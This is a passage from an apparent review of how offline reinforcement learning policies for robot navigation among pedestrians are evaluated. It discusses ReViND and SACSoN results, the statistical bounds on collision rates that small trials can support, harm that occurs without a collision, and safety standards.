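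Their measures are also narrow. Chhetri and colleagues classify collisions, success and time as non-social measures, and the smallest distance to a person as a social one. By that definition, 38 of the 85 papers used no social measure, and neither offline paper includes one in its main results. Only 16 of the 85 papers surveyed people on the spot, and only six of those included somebody else's algorithm. A robot's good rating is hard to interpret if the participants had no other robot to compare it with.

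### Offline reinforcement learning on suburban lawns

Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*, showed that a policy trained only on recordings could drive a real robot over long distances. Their system, ReViND, learned from 30 hours of public recordings made in an office park. It then drove a wheeled Clearpath Jackal through five suburban sites, using a camera and GPS, with no further training.

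ReViND uses IQL to learn both a policy and the value of getting from one place to another. Before the test, someone drove the robot around each site to collect images and positions, which became the points of a map. ReViND links these points and uses the negative of the learned value as the weight of each link. It then searches for the route with the lowest total weight, and the IQL policy steers the robot to the next point.

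In one experiment, the robot lost 1 point for each step, but only 0.25 for a step on grass, so it had a reason to make detours across lawns. The table shows how many of five runs reached the goal, with the average share of time on grass in brackets.

| Method | Under 50 m | 50 to 150 m | 150 to 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL alone | 3 (0.37) | 1 (0.29) | 0 (0.16) |
| Behaviour cloning with a map | 5 (0.07) | 4 (0.09) | 3 (0.14) |
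| ReViND | 5 (0.47) | 4 (0.84) | 4 (0.78) |

Whether the robot reached its goal depended largely on having a map. ReViND, which uses offline reinforcement learning, reached 13 of 15 goals and behavior cloning with a map reached 12, so reinforcement learning had no clear effect on arrivals. It did change the route greatly, because ReViND followed the preference for grass, which cloning could not do.

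This is good evidence that offline reinforcement learning can optimise a chosen reward on a physical robot, but almost no evidence about safety near pedestrians. Shah and colleagues mention cars and other moving obstacles at the sites, but they report no encounters with pedestrians, and the reward had no term for people. They measured how far the robot got before a disengagement, so somebody was presumably ready to take over. Two failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 2% to 40%.

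### Learning to leave people's paths unchanged

SACSoN, by Hirose and colleagues (2023), is much closer to the problem of crowds. It trains a robot offline to disturb people as little as possible, though without learning Q-values. One part of its objective is

$$J_{cp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{h}^{stop}_{t+i} - \hat{h}_{t+i}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the position a neural network predicts for the nearest moving pedestrian if the robot carries out its plan, and $\hat{h}^{stop}$ is the predicted position if the robot stops at once. The sum covers the next eight steps. A plan gets a penalty if it would push the pedestrian half a metre off their path, and training changes the policy to reduce that penalty. Another term penalises coming within 45 centimetres of the pedestrian.

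Training the network requires examples of people reacting to a robot, which careful operators record only occasionally during ordinary driving. Hirose and colleagues therefore collected half of their 75 hours of recordings with a policy that deliberately approached people. The robot recorded more than 4,000 interactions over 24 days in five office environments, with a remote operator helping when it got stuck.

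SACSoN tested three policies 15 times each, five times in each of three places, over distances of 13 to 38 metres. ExAug, the earlier method that SACSoN builds on, has no terms for people.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExAug | 12 of 15 | 20 | 6 | 85.2 s |
| SACSoN, ordinary recordings | 10 of 15 | 8 | 11 | 84.9 s |
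| SACSoN, recordings with extra encounters | 15 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 57.6 s |

Hirose and colleagues describe the policy trained on ordinary recordings as conservative, but it got stuck, hit objects more often than the other policies and hit eight pedestrians. Recording more encounters made the robot better at reaching its goal and avoiding people.

The drop from 20 collisions to one is too large to be chance, unless a few runs account for most of the 20. The remaining collision rate is much less certain, because one run in 15 with a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third. Pedestrians in the test also walked around the robot to create similar encounters for each policy, and moved away after a collision so that it could continue. In the later SELFI tests, which used different places and set walking paths, a fine-tuned version of SACSoN hit pedestrians 12 times in 15 laps.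 The test setup can evidently change the number of collisions greatly.

Seventeen people, most of them students, also walked around the robot and rated all three policies without knowing which was running. They preferred SACSoN with the extra encounters on all four questions. Hirose and colleagues did not measure how far the robot pushed people off their intended paths, which the objective was meant to reduce. Time in personal space is a reasonable substitute, but it misses cases where the robot makes people change course from further away.

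### Two demonstrations with five pedestrians

Su and colleagues tested their policy on a physical robot, which reached a goal a few metres ahead without touching any of the five pedestrians who passed in front of it. Chen, Fu and colleagues ran IQL with their learned reward on a TurtleBot4, which also got past five pedestrians. In both tests, a laptop calculated the robot's next move from the laser scans.

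Neither paper gives the number of runs, describes the participants, or reports whether someone stood ready to stop the robot. Neither reports testing another method on the robot for comparison. The demonstrations show that the software can detect people and steer around them in real time, but not how often it fails. Chen, Fu and colleagues say they plan more systematic real-world experiments.

Tests of this size are not unusual. The DR-MPC tests had six runs per controller, and the video-trained policy had 20 trials. The failure-aware method and Yao and colleagues' robot have no published run counts.

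### How many encounters a safety claim needs

If a robot gets through $n$ independent encounters without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision probability per encounter is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At this probability, a robot would have only a 5% chance of getting through all $n$ encounters without a collision. For five encounters the bound is 45%, so a robot that hits nearly half the people it meets could still produce the same demonstration by luck.

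Even that upper bound assumes five independent tests. Five people who cross the floor during a single run are not independent tests, because the robot's sensors, starting position and route are the same for all of them. If the run counts as one test, the upper bound is 95%.

| Bound to support | Encounters needed with no collision | With one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
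| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At one encounter a minute, 299 encounters would take five hours and 2,995 would take about 50. The longer test would be laborious but feasible, since Hirose and colleagues' robot recorded its 4,000 interactions in 75 hours. If the 2,995 encounters involved varied people and places and no collisions, they would support a bound of 0.1%.

Whether a collision rate of 0.1% per encounter is good enough depends on how many people the robot meets. A robot that meets 200 people a day would hit someone every five days on average. To support a claim that such a robot would have at most one collision a year, testing would have to cover nearly 220,000 encounters without a collision.

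The tests also have to count interventions. If a supervisor stops the robot just before it touches somebody, the policy has failed even though there was no collision. A bound that doesn't count such runs as failures applies only while the robot is supervised.

Trepella and colleagues came closer to a systematic test with 320 runs on a Jackal robot. They ran each of eight controllers five times in each of eight situations, including an oncoming walker in a corridor, a narrow turn and a curious person who tried to block the robot's path. The robot hit people in seven runs and walls or other fixed obstacles in eight. It timed out in 24 runs, and its navigation software failed in three. The most reliable controller, a version of the dynamic window approach that penalizes paths through the space in front of people, succeeded in all 40 runs, although that result is still compatible with a true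 failure rate of 7%.

None of the eight controllers used reinforcement learning. Trepella and colleagues had intended to include it, but most of the policies they considered generalised poorly to the real robot. One popular model made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. In that time, the robot at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second and a person approaching at one metre per second would get 3.2 metres closer, in a test area of four metres by five.

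This is a reason for caution about offline policies, but the paper does not say that any of the rejected policies had learned offline. The conditions were also easier than in a public building, because the controllers received everyone's exact position from motion-capture cameras and the robot did not have to detect people itself.

### Harm without a collision

A collision rate measures only part of a robot's safety, and a robot that never touches anybody can still frighten people or get in their way. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Perez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) lists eight principles, including safety, comfort, legibility, politeness and responsiveness to context.

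In Trepella and colleagues' corridor experiment, two controllers reached the goal in all five runs without hitting the oncoming person. Participants gave one an average of 3.85 out of 5 and the other 1.75, including 1.4 for safety. These averages are rough because each run received only one rating, but collision counts alone would not distinguish the two controllers.

A robot can also cause harm by stopping. At the narrow turn, a cautious version of the dynamic window approach stayed further from people than any other controller, but failed four out of five runs. It stopped halfway round the corner just as a pedestrian appeared. Participants rated it 3.6 for safety and 1.0 for naturalness. In a hospital, a robot stuck there could block a bed or a wheelchair.

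SACSoN's objective compares the robot's plan with stopping on the spot, so a robot that has already stopped in a doorway gets no penalty for disturbing people, even if everybody has to squeeze past it. Hirose and colleagues mention that the objective could instead compare the plan with having no robot there, which would count this kind of disturbance.

Collisions also differ in severity. A 20-kilogram robot has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at half a metre per second and 10 joules at one metre per second. The usual reward deducts the same amount for a collision at either speed, and the collision rate counts each once. Collision energy is among the measures that Chhetri and colleagues found in the literature, and reporting it, or just the speed at impact, would take little extra effort. Speed alone doesn't determine the harm, because a slow robot can still trip somebody or knock a walking stick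 away.

Some people face greater risks than the tests show. Trepella and colleagues' participants were all between 20 and 40, and most of those who rated SACSoN were students. A child may run up to a robot, and someone with a walking frame may be unable to step aside. Simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot don't step aside for it either, but their falls aren't simulated. Software that detects people by their legs may miss somebody in a wheelchair. The collision rate could therefore be high among the people most likely to get hurt even if the average is low.

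It remains uncertain which measures best reflect people's experience. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) warns that existing measures often lack evidence that they match people's perceptions, and proposes learning a measure from ratings of complete robot paths. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) also describes aligning measurements with human judgement as an open challenge. Trepella and colleagues found that some of the best-liked controllers spent a lot of time very close to people, so distance alone is not a reliable guide to comfort.

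### Safety standards and accident reports

A low average collision rate in a simulator would not be enough to meet ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. The standard covers design, protective measures and user information, and is based on identifying hazards and reducing them. ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, gives limits on force and pressure when industrial robots touch people. These limits are for adult workers, so a developer can't assume that they protect a child or a frail patient.

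A learned policy should therefore be paired with a separate protective system that can slow or stop the robot regardless of the policy's output. Engineers can test this system on its own, with known speeds and stopping distances. It can reduce the force of an impact, though stopping among moving people has its own risks.

Accidents with robots in public places could add evidence that small trials miss. But a delivery robot that hits somebody may have been following a conventional planner, a learned policy or a remote operator, and the cause may also be a fault in a sensor or the brakes. An accident is evidence about offline reinforcement learning only if investigators establish that an offline-trained policy chose the movement and that no other part of the system failed. To calculate an accident rate, they would also need to know how many people the robots had passed without incident.
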